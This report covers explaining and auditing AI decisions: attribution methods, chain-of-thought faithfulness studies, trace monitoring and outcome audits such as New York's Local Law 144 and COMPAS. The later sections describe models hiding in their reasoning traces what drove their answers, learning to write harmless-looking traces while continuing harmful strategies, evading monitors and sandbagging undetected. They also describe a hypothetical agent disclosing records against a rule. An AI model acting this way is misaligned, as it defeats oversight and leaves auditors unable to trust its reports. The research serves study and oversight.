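The refused applicant's target is 10. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for both income and debt, and two years for time in work. With λ = 1, the search settles on cutting her debt by about 9,400, which gives a score of 9.83 and still fails. As λ grows, the cut approaches 10,000. Two simple answers reach the target exactly:

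- with a debt of 10,000, her score is 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 + 3 = 10
- with an income of 65,000, her score is 2 × 6.5 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 10

Both are true, and the lender can confirm each by running the model once. The debt answer has a distance of 1 and the income answer 1.5, so the search selects the debt answer. If incomes typically varied by 20,000, the income answer would have a distance of 0.75 and the search would select it instead, even though the refusal was the same.

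An applicant with savings can act on the debt answer, while one who expects a promotion would prefer the income answer. The debt answer also helps someone who really owes 10,000, because it points her to the entry the clerk mistyped. Wachter and colleagues count this kind of check among the main uses of counterfactuals, and suggest that several varied answers will often help more than the single closest one.

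Their experiments show how much the distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. With plain squared distances, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 to help produce an average prediction. With the measure above, it changed the exam score but not the earlier grades. For the two Black students in the printed results, it also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that predictions don't depend on race, because it describes only some of the facts on which a prediction depends.

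The search also treats the inputs as independent, which they rarely are. If the applicant waits a year for a raise, she will have worked for four years and will need an income of only 60,000.

The second conditional therefore does not always hold. The second lender can truthfully give the applicant both answers, and she can use them, even though nobody can interpret the lender's network.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

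Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post-hoc explanation for serious decisions. She writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model, and the organisation could use it instead. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and people can't know whether to trust the one they receive.

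The argument assumes that an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It is nearly right about such imitations. The loan formula is a partial exception, since it reproduces every score of the second lender's network without being the network. Rudin would reply that the second lender should use the formula instead, and there is no obvious reason not to. But a counterfactual doesn't imitate the model. The sentence "with 10,000 less debt, you would have been approved" is about a single altered application. It is either true or false, and it can be true even though it omits nearly everything about the model.

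Rudin has another objection that this reply doesn't answer. Two models can make the same predictions from different inputs. A program that predicts reoffending might use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in US data. Someone could then fit an accurate imitation that uses race, and wrongly tell a defendant that the program rated him high-risk because he is Black. Rudin says that ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't apply to comparing predictions with later arrests, which requires no imitation. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

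Rudin advises using interpretable models from the start. She calls it a myth that they must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained far more by examining the results and correcting the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well. Loan applications are also tabular data with meaningful columns, so a lender that prefers a black-box model should show what it gains by using one.

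*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists routinely explain things with idealised models that are strictly false, and that interpretable models are simplifications too. The comparison holds for a researcher who studies creditworthiness in general, but not for the refused applicant. The formula may describe only crudely who repays loans, but it is exactly what the lender used to refuse her, whereas an approximation of a network is not.

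*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) accepts Rudin's criticism but argues that her remedy is no longer available in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. The remedy is still available for the loan model, though not for the email agent. Leonelli also claims that post-hoc explanations have "no formal relationship to the reasoning process that produced the output". Shapley values do have an exact mathematical relationship to the model's outputs, though they don't describe its internal steps.

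Leonelli's alternative is to use the language model only to read the documents and a Bayesian network for the reasoning. The network is a diagram of variables and explicit probabilities that experts write and others can inspect. Someone refused a benefit could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. Leonelli concedes that translating free text into the diagram's variables is an unsolved problem. An error in that translation would do the same harm as the clerk's typing mistake, which a readable formula did not prevent.

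The cross-disciplinary critique *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further than Rudin. It calls the field paradoxical and proposes, among other things, certifying how well systems perform instead of explaining them afterwards. A regulator could use certification to find out whether the lender's scores predict repayment, but it would not help the applicant work out which of her figures to check.

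### Why explanation methods disagree

Several methods assign a number to each input, and the numbers often conflict, even for a model as transparent as the loan formula. The table shows the results of three common calculations for the refused applicant, with the Shapley calculation repeated using two other reference applicants, each of whom scores exactly 10.

| Calculation | Income | Debt | Years in work |
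|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: change in score per unit of input | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input: points each input adds to the score | 10 | −6 | 3 |
| Shapley, against the average applicant | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Shapley, against the same applicant with a debt of 10,000 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley, against the same applicant with an income of 65,000 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. Income is the largest item in one row and zero in another, and its sign changes, because each row is the answer to a different question. The last two rows repeat the two counterfactuals in another form. For refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know why she fell short of approval. Their argument rules out some references, but the table shows that two of those remaining can still give opposite answers.

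Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered disagreements between explanation methods. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal. A bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

They built six measures from the interviews. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. A stricter measure, rank agreement, also requires each shared input to have the same position. Debt and income are the two largest inputs in both of the first two rows of the table, so feature agreement for k = 2 is 1. Debt comes first in one row and income in the other, so rank agreement is 0.

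Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on eight models across four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset, which has 20 inputs to COMPAS's seven, and stronger still on text. However, SHAP agreed closely with LIME, which fits a linear approximation to the model around a single case, when both divided images into large patches. Their rank correlation was 0.90.

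In an online study, data scientists chose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. An analyst who wanted to make a decision look reasonable could therefore pick the most convenient explanation, and no colleague could call it a mistake.

Checking whether several explanation methods agree helps only a little. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement as evidence that a result isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the result is right. Methods that share an assumption can also share an error, which comparing them can't reveal.

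### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers test the faithfulness of explanations in ways that can conflict. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score drops when a tester removes the inputs that the explanation names. Another, sufficiency, is how much of the score remains when the tester keeps only those inputs. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

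In their credit example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour different notices, one naming only the short credit history and the other only the missed payments. Removing the short history cuts the risk score by 4 and removing the missed payments cuts it by 3, so comprehensiveness favours the history. Sufficiency favours the missed payments, because keeping only them leaves an added risk of 3. Keeping only the short history leaves none, because it matters only in combination with heavy credit use.

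Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken, because one tests whether the refusal depended on a factor and the other tests whether the factor was enough to produce the score. A lender has to decide which claim it is making in its notice before anyone can test whether the notice is faithful. Some tests are also too easy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that methods designed so that their contributions add up will automatically pass a test of whether they do.

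Another approach is to test explanation methods on artificial data, where the tester already knows which inputs affect the outcome. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated 5,000 cases with 20 inputs each, only five or six of which affected the outcome, and trained a neural network on them. The test compared each method's ranking of the inputs with a ranking derived from the formula that generated the data. When the outcome depended on the inputs linearly, the average rank correlation was 0.70 for LIME and 0.64 for SHAP. When it depended on products of inputs, the correlation fell to 0.23 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. On that second task, LIME assigned 63% of its total attribution to inputs that had no effect on the outcome, and SHAP assigned about half.

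Katakam works at the credit company Credit Karma and was promoting a new method, which scored 0.53 on the harder task. The test also probably counted some faithful descriptions of the network as errors, because the network fitted its training data perfectly, including the random noise, and so had likely learned to use some of the irrelevant inputs. Katakam then compared the methods on real data from 30,000 credit card customers by replacing each method's top-ranked inputs with their averages, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. The five methods' results were too close for any to stand out.

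*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built new predictors from a model's explanations, on 13 datasets, to test how much of the model the explanations preserve. SHAP did best and LIME worst, and the new predictors came close to the original black box. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model's predictions, but it can't establish which inputs the model used, as Rudin's example about race shows.

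SHAP and LIME do less well at showing the direction of an effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then altered the features and measured the effects. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.26 with the measured effects, but its estimates of direction correlated at −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. SHAP might do better on a credit model, since the inside of a language model is an unusually hard case. But *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which compared models of nearly equal accuracy on simpler tasks such as rating wine, also found that neither SHAP nor LIME gets the direction of change entirely right. A wrong direction is the worst kind of error for a refused applicant, because it could lead her to change the wrong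 thing.

Users also cannot rely on the goodness-of-fit score that comes with a LIME explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) changed how the software represented numerical inputs, for example by grouping them into bands. LIME's attributions shifted, but the score stayed almost constant.

### What a post-hoc explanation is evidence of

A Shapley value is evidence about the gap between one case and a reference. People often read it as advice about what to change, which is safe for the loan formula but not for a network. Suppose a third lender's network agrees with the formula when the applicant owes 10,000 or 20,000, but gives lower scores in between. For an applicant who owes 20,000, debt still contributes −3 when the reference is the same applicant owing 10,000, yet paying off 5,000 would lower her score.

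Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about the model's behavior. They add that running the model repeatedly can work better once the question is precise. In the example, a single run with a debt of 15,000 would reveal the dip.

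A faithful explanation describes only one model. Suppose income and years in work are so closely correlated that one network can rely on income and another on years with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would put income first for one network and years in work first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses cases like this to prove that no ranking can be at once faithful, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions and found that their SHAP values differed. A chart of SHAP values therefore can't show a bank that higher income makes people more likely to repay.

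An explanation also provides little evidence about whether the model is any good. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) supports the practice but cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. Krishna and colleagues note that people can also make explanations that mislead an inspector.

The most dependable post-hoc explanations make a narrow claim that someone else can check by running the model. This is possible to some extent even for the email agent, whose log couldn't show whether a detail in an email came from the customer's file or from an old complaint. If the company still has the same records and version of the model, it can run the task 20 times with the complaint and 20 times without it. If the detail appears in 18 emails with the complaint and 17 without, the complaint probably made little difference, but if it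 appears in 18 and 2, the complaint had a large effect. The company needs repeated runs because the model's output varies, so the test can only measure a tendency. It can't establish why the agent included the detail in the one email that the customer received.

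## Reasons stated by the system itself

Unlike a credit-scoring network, a language model can write out a reason for what it does. It may do so in a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before it answers or acts. It may also write a rationale afterwards, for example when an employee asks it why it sent an email.

A language model generates text piece by piece, each depending on what came before, so a trace written before the answer can help to cause it. A rationale written after the decision can only describe the cause, and may do so incorrectly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an inaccurate rationale from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced the activity inside the model as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding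 a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup.

### The hint test

Researchers usually can't observe why a model gave an answer, so they plant a reason and check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed the usual steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
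2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option in 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 50/200, or 25%. In the other 150 cases, the hint seems to have changed the answer, but the trace gives some other reason. The rate excludes the 800 questions on which the model didn't switch.

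Some switches may also happen by chance. If the model would have moved to the hinted option in 20 of the 200 cases without the hint, those 20 should be excluded, and the rate should be 50/180, or 28%. Young reduced this problem by turning off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output.

### What the experiments found

The test goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't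 need the part of the trace that was altered. How much the answers depended on the traces varied widely between tasks.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats the caution that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

In 2025, Anthropic gave the hint test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. Young reports that when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed trace isn't necessarily more faithful. When reward-based training made a model rely on hints more, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

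Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Five of the six kinds were written text, which produced 10,276 switched answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size only weakly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test defined acknowledging a hint more broadly.

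The definition makes a large difference. Young classified the same traces in two ways. The first used the model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The second used a keyword search to accept any trace with a telltale phrase, and a panel of three models to judge the rest.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
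| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A trace can mention the professor's opinion and then give an unrelated argument for the same option. The keyword search counts such a trace as faithful, but the judge may not. The keyword result could be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the opinion came up in the model's reasoning, but finding out why the model chose the option requires the stricter judgement.

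Young also searched for keywords in both the traces and the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the trace anyway. A company that keeps only the final answers loses most of the mentions, though it may have no choice. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have reasons to withhold raw traces, including the risk that competitors will train models on them.

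### Factors that loan decisions leave unmentioned

The problem also occurs without artificial hints planted in exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces on unaltered standard test questions, although reasoning models generally did better than others.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned factors in decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter, then write two versions of each application that differed only in one factor. Seven models decided on both versions, and the researchers examined the cases where a model approved only one. They reported a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if the model favored one version over the other by more than chance would explain and cited the factor as a reason in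 at most 30% of these cases. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

A single sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or roughly 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in its reasoning for rejecting one version, but as outweighed by her creditworthiness in its reasoning for approving the other.

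A reviewer who read only one of the traces would have found nothing wrong, since a loan officer could reasonably take either view of the ratio. The influence of religion shows only when someone compares the two traces. If the lender in this report's example used such a model, it could send the refused applicant an accurate figure for her debt and a reason that doesn't account for the refusal.

Most of the effects were small, and about a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The evidence on religion is stronger, because an imbalance that large would occur less than once in a million tests if religion made no difference.

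### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Barez and colleagues consider a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. They argue that the design of current language models makes these conditions hard to meet. A model processes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. A model may also have several routes to the same answer, so if someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12. In another of their examples, a trace gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13, with no sign of a correction. Yet they estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret models.

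Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out, and a trace that omits the hint may still describe other factors that affected the answer. They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the relevant traces omitted the hint. They then applied other tests to those traces, such as replacing the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed another test. In a later version of the paper, they report the same pattern in reasoning models.

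They also measured whether a trace can carry the effect of a hint it never mentions. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives question x and trace c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint added, and cₕ the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

The researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint from the question but keeping the trace it led to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.10 with the original question and trace, 0.40 with only the hint added, and 0.35 with only the trace replaced. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every model and dataset. Even traces that never mentioned the professor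 moved the models towards the professor's answer.

This is good evidence that a trace affects the decision, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. An incomplete trace is as unhelpful as a false one when the auditor needs to know whether an applicant's religion influenced the decision. Religion could have its whole effect through a trace that discusses only her debt, and nobody reading the trace would find out.

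Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They generated 128 traces for each question, kept those that led to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 such traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for one model, which they take as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would get a similar result, because the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An auditor investigating a decision usually has only the one trace that preceded it.

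*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's reasoning trace can omit key factors even when the task is too hard to do without one, though it studied only harmless behaviours in models of up to 31 billion parameters. The paper also notes a flaw in its measure. A model could get a perfect score by naming every input as influential, but a refusal letter that did this would not tell the applicant which inputs led to the decision.

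### What a stated reason is worth to an auditor

An unfaithful reason doesn't describe what produced the decision, so an auditor could dismiss it as worthless evidence. Barez and colleagues don't go quite that far. They advise against treating a trace as sufficient without further checks, but they also discuss the view that an unfaithful reason can still be useful. For example, a model might reach a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases, then justify it from textbook knowledge. A doctor could still use the textbook argument to check the diagnosis.

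*Follow the Norm* argues that a forum judges the account it receives, so even a rationale written after the decision counts as evidence.

Suppose a company forbids its email agent to send a customer's records to anyone else without her written consent. A man writes to ask about her unpaid invoice, and the agent sends him her full payment history. The agent's stated reason is that he is her accountant and needs the history to settle the invoice. This reason sounds acceptable, but her file contains no written consent.

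An auditor can tell from the log and the file that the agent broke the rule, without using the agent's rationale. The rationale is still useful because it contains a factual claim that the auditor can check. If the only source for that claim is the man's own email, the company should test whether its agent accepts whatever strangers write about themselves.

An auditor who judges whether the rationale justifies the disclosure also reaches the right verdict, because the rule has no exception for accountants. The company then has to defend the reason or admit that it was a bad one. This test can fail if the company changes its rule to allow disclosures to a customer's accountant, and the man really is her accountant. The rationale would then justify what the agent did, so the auditor would close the case. Yet the agent might have sent the history to anyone who asked firmly enough. If so, it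 could next send the history to the customer's former husband, and the audit would have done nothing to prevent that.

*Follow the Norm* gives some support to both sides. The researchers trained three models on examples of people breaking norms of fairness, then gave them workplace and family dilemmas. In one dilemma, an HR system discovers that an unqualified person was selected through favouritism, and it must either process the decision silently or leak the data to the person who lost out. Two researchers sorted the models' rationales by type without knowing which training each model had received. After the norm-breaking training, 85% of the rationales from one model, LLaMA, appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The original LLaMA mostly cited rules or moral principles. The rationales therefore reflected a real change in the model's training.

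However, when the researchers added an instruction to be honest and fair, every sampled rationale from the same norm-breaking model appealed to moral principle. Each of these percentages comes from only about 20 rationales, but the effect is large. A company writes its agent's standing instructions, so it could probably get respectable reasons by asking for them. The paper also reports that whether a model recognized a moral rule in its rationale didn't predict whether it followed the rule. The models trained on norm-breaking gave the most explicit and consistent accounts, which are harder for a forum to contest than vague ones.

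An auditor should therefore treat a stated reason as a claim to investigate. Evaluating the stated reason is enough to determine whether the company can justify a disclosure, but the auditor needs further evidence to determine why the disclosure happened.

### Proof of a cause and warning of a problem

Establishing a cause requires changing something and seeing what happens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess by reading traces, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they can assess only by intervening in the process. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a format for recording agents' reasoning, includes an intervention to test whether the reasons are "decisive rather than decorative": removing the evidence a verdict cites should change the verdict.

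To test whether the man's claim to be an accountant got him the payment history, the company could run the request repeatedly with and without the claim, as in the earlier test with the old complaint. This test can miss a real cause if another cause is enough to produce the same result. If the man's urgent tone would also have got him the history, removing only the claim would change nothing.

A trace can be a useful warning without meeting this standard. If the email agent writes in its trace that the rule forbids a disclosure but nobody will check, the company should hold the email, whether or not that sentence describes what drives the agent. The warning's value depends on how often such sentences accompany bad actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent prepares 1,000 emails, 10 of which would break the rule. An automatic monitor reads the traces and flags 7 of those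 10, along with 20 harmless emails. An employee then has to read 27 emails to stop 7 violations, which most companies would think worthwhile. But 3 violations remain among the 973 emails the monitor passed, so an unflagged trace doesn't prove that an email is acceptable.

OpenAI has said that monitoring of this kind would probably have caught its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, if it had been running. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for relying on such monitoring. The model must write a trace and need it for complex tasks, people must be able to read the trace, and the trace must match the model's actual computation. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour better than one that sees only the model's actions. If a monitor without the traces would have flagged 6 of the 10 bad emails, the traces helped catch only one more. A trace can still serve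 as a warning without matching the computation, since an unfaithful trace can contain an incriminating sentence.

Training can remove suspicious content from a model's reasoning traces without stopping the behaviour it revealed. Barez and colleagues report that when developers penalise such content, a model can learn to write harmless-looking traces while continuing the harmful strategy. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists less deliberate causes, such as traces accidentally reaching the grader during training, and adds badly specified rewards. A model may also come to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

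This kind of monitoring may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its traces contain and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, that it saw no sign of hidden messages in the traces, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions.

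Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. They compared what the three companies publish and found that none reports on all five conditions. Most of the figures come from the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. But these admissions are more credible than a claim of improvement would be, because a developer has little to gain from announcing that its new model is harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors will need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

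## Auditing a system without explaining it

Outcome audits ignore the model's internals. They are therefore the easiest place to look for a counterexample to the third conditional, under which nobody can audit a system without an explanation of its decisions.

### Comparing approval rates

Suppose an auditor has a list of the lender's applicants that shows only each person's sex and whether the lender approved the loan. It approved 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold of the 80% rule.

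A gap like this could arise by chance even if the lender treats both groups alike. The usual check divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary at random:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for everyone together. Here p is 102/200, or 0.51, so z is 0.18/0.071, or about 2.5. If men and women had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would turn up about 1% of the time.

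A smaller lender that approves 30 of 50 men and 21 of 50 women has the same ratio of 0.70, but its z is only about 1.8. Chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Auditors conventionally want a figure below 5%, so the smaller lender avoids a finding only because it had fewer applicants. Conversely, a large bank can satisfy the 80% rule even when its disparity is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 5,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 50% and 46% give a ratio of 0.92 and a z of 4.0. An audit standard therefore needs to specify requirements for both the ratio, which measures the size of a disparity, and z, which measures how hard it is to attribute to chance.

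### Changing one attribute at a time

Neither number accounts for differences between the applicants. If the women who apply have more debt than the men, the loan formula will approve fewer of them, even though it has no input for sex. A paired test removes such differences by changing only one attribute of an application, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion. The method is older than AI. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites tests of car dealers in which women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men who used the same negotiating strategy.

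Suppose an auditor submits 100 pairs to a lender whose model reads the applicant's name. The lender approves 60 of the applications with a man's name and 42 of those with a woman's, as before. It approves both versions in 41 pairs and neither in 39. In 19 pairs it approves only the man, and in one pair only the woman. The 80 pairs with matching results provide no evidence of a difference, so the test uses the other 20:

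z = (19 − 1) / √(19 + 1) = 4.0.

The same approval rates gave a z of 2.5 with 200 unrelated applicants. The paired test is stronger because the two versions can't differ in income or debt.

The loan formula would pass every paired test for sex and could still have a ratio of 0.70. Both results would be correct, since the paired test shows whether sex itself changes a decision and the ratio shows whether the rule affects men and women unequally. An auditor who uses only one can miss what the other would find, and any sample of queries can miss rare behaviour.

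Strictly speaking, a paired test produces explanations. Each of the 19 pairs supports the statement "with a man's name, she would have been approved", which is a counterfactual explanation of one decision. Comparing approval rates doesn't explain any individual decision, so it is the clearer counterexample to the third conditional.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early effects, describes it as the world's first law requiring such audits of commercial products. The study avoids the official term "bias audit" because the audits measure only disparate impact (unequal selection rates)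 by race and gender, and not, for example, by age or disability.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Most of the published audits met the 80% rule. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding less favourable audits because publishing a disparity could lead to a lawsuit. A company's lawyers might consider breaking the law "less risky than providing evidence for such litigation". But a missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer might not use a tool that the law covers.

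In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. He judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed, while the department had found one. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the audit as a sign of where regulation is heading.

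The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. None of these reported failures came from the difficulty of explaining a model. An auditor needs to know that a hiring tool exists in order to test it, but doesn't need to understand how it works.

### COMPAS and the choice of standard

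An outcome audit needs a standard, and people may disagree about which one applies. ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is the best-known case. The journalists compared the scores with later arrests and found that, among defendants with no later arrest, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

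Both claims can be true at once, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants with a later arrest | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants the program flags as high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged defendants with a later arrest | 30 | 12 |
| Northpointe's measure: share of flagged defendants with a later arrest | 30/40 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% |
| ProPublica's measure: share of defendants without a later arrest whom the program flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

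The program catches 60% of the later arrests in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. Yet someone in group A who is never arrested again is four times as likely to have received a flag. The measures are linked by an identity:

F = T × (1 − P)/P × b/(1 − b),

where F is ProPublica's measure, P is Northpointe's, T is the share of later arrests that the program catches, and b is the share of the group with a later arrest. If P and T are the same for two groups but b differs, F has to differ too, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, state the general point that no algorithm can meet every acceptable criterion of fairness at once.

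Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled this argument, because the two sides disagreed about what was fair to defendants, not about how the program worked. Both measures also depend on arrests, which don't reliably show who committed crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a program can look accurate by predicting police behavior. The lender has a different problem with this kind of audit, because it learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans but never whether the people it refused would have.

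### Checking the procedure

An auditor can also check how an organisation built and released its system. Akula and Garibay describe seven levels of access for auditors. At the lowest, which they call process access, the auditor works through checklists without access to the algorithm. They consider this most suitable when the stakes are low. At the next level, the auditor can run the model on invented inputs, which is enough for a paired test. By the fourth, the auditor also has the real inputs and outcomes, and can check for the kind of error that ProPublica reported.

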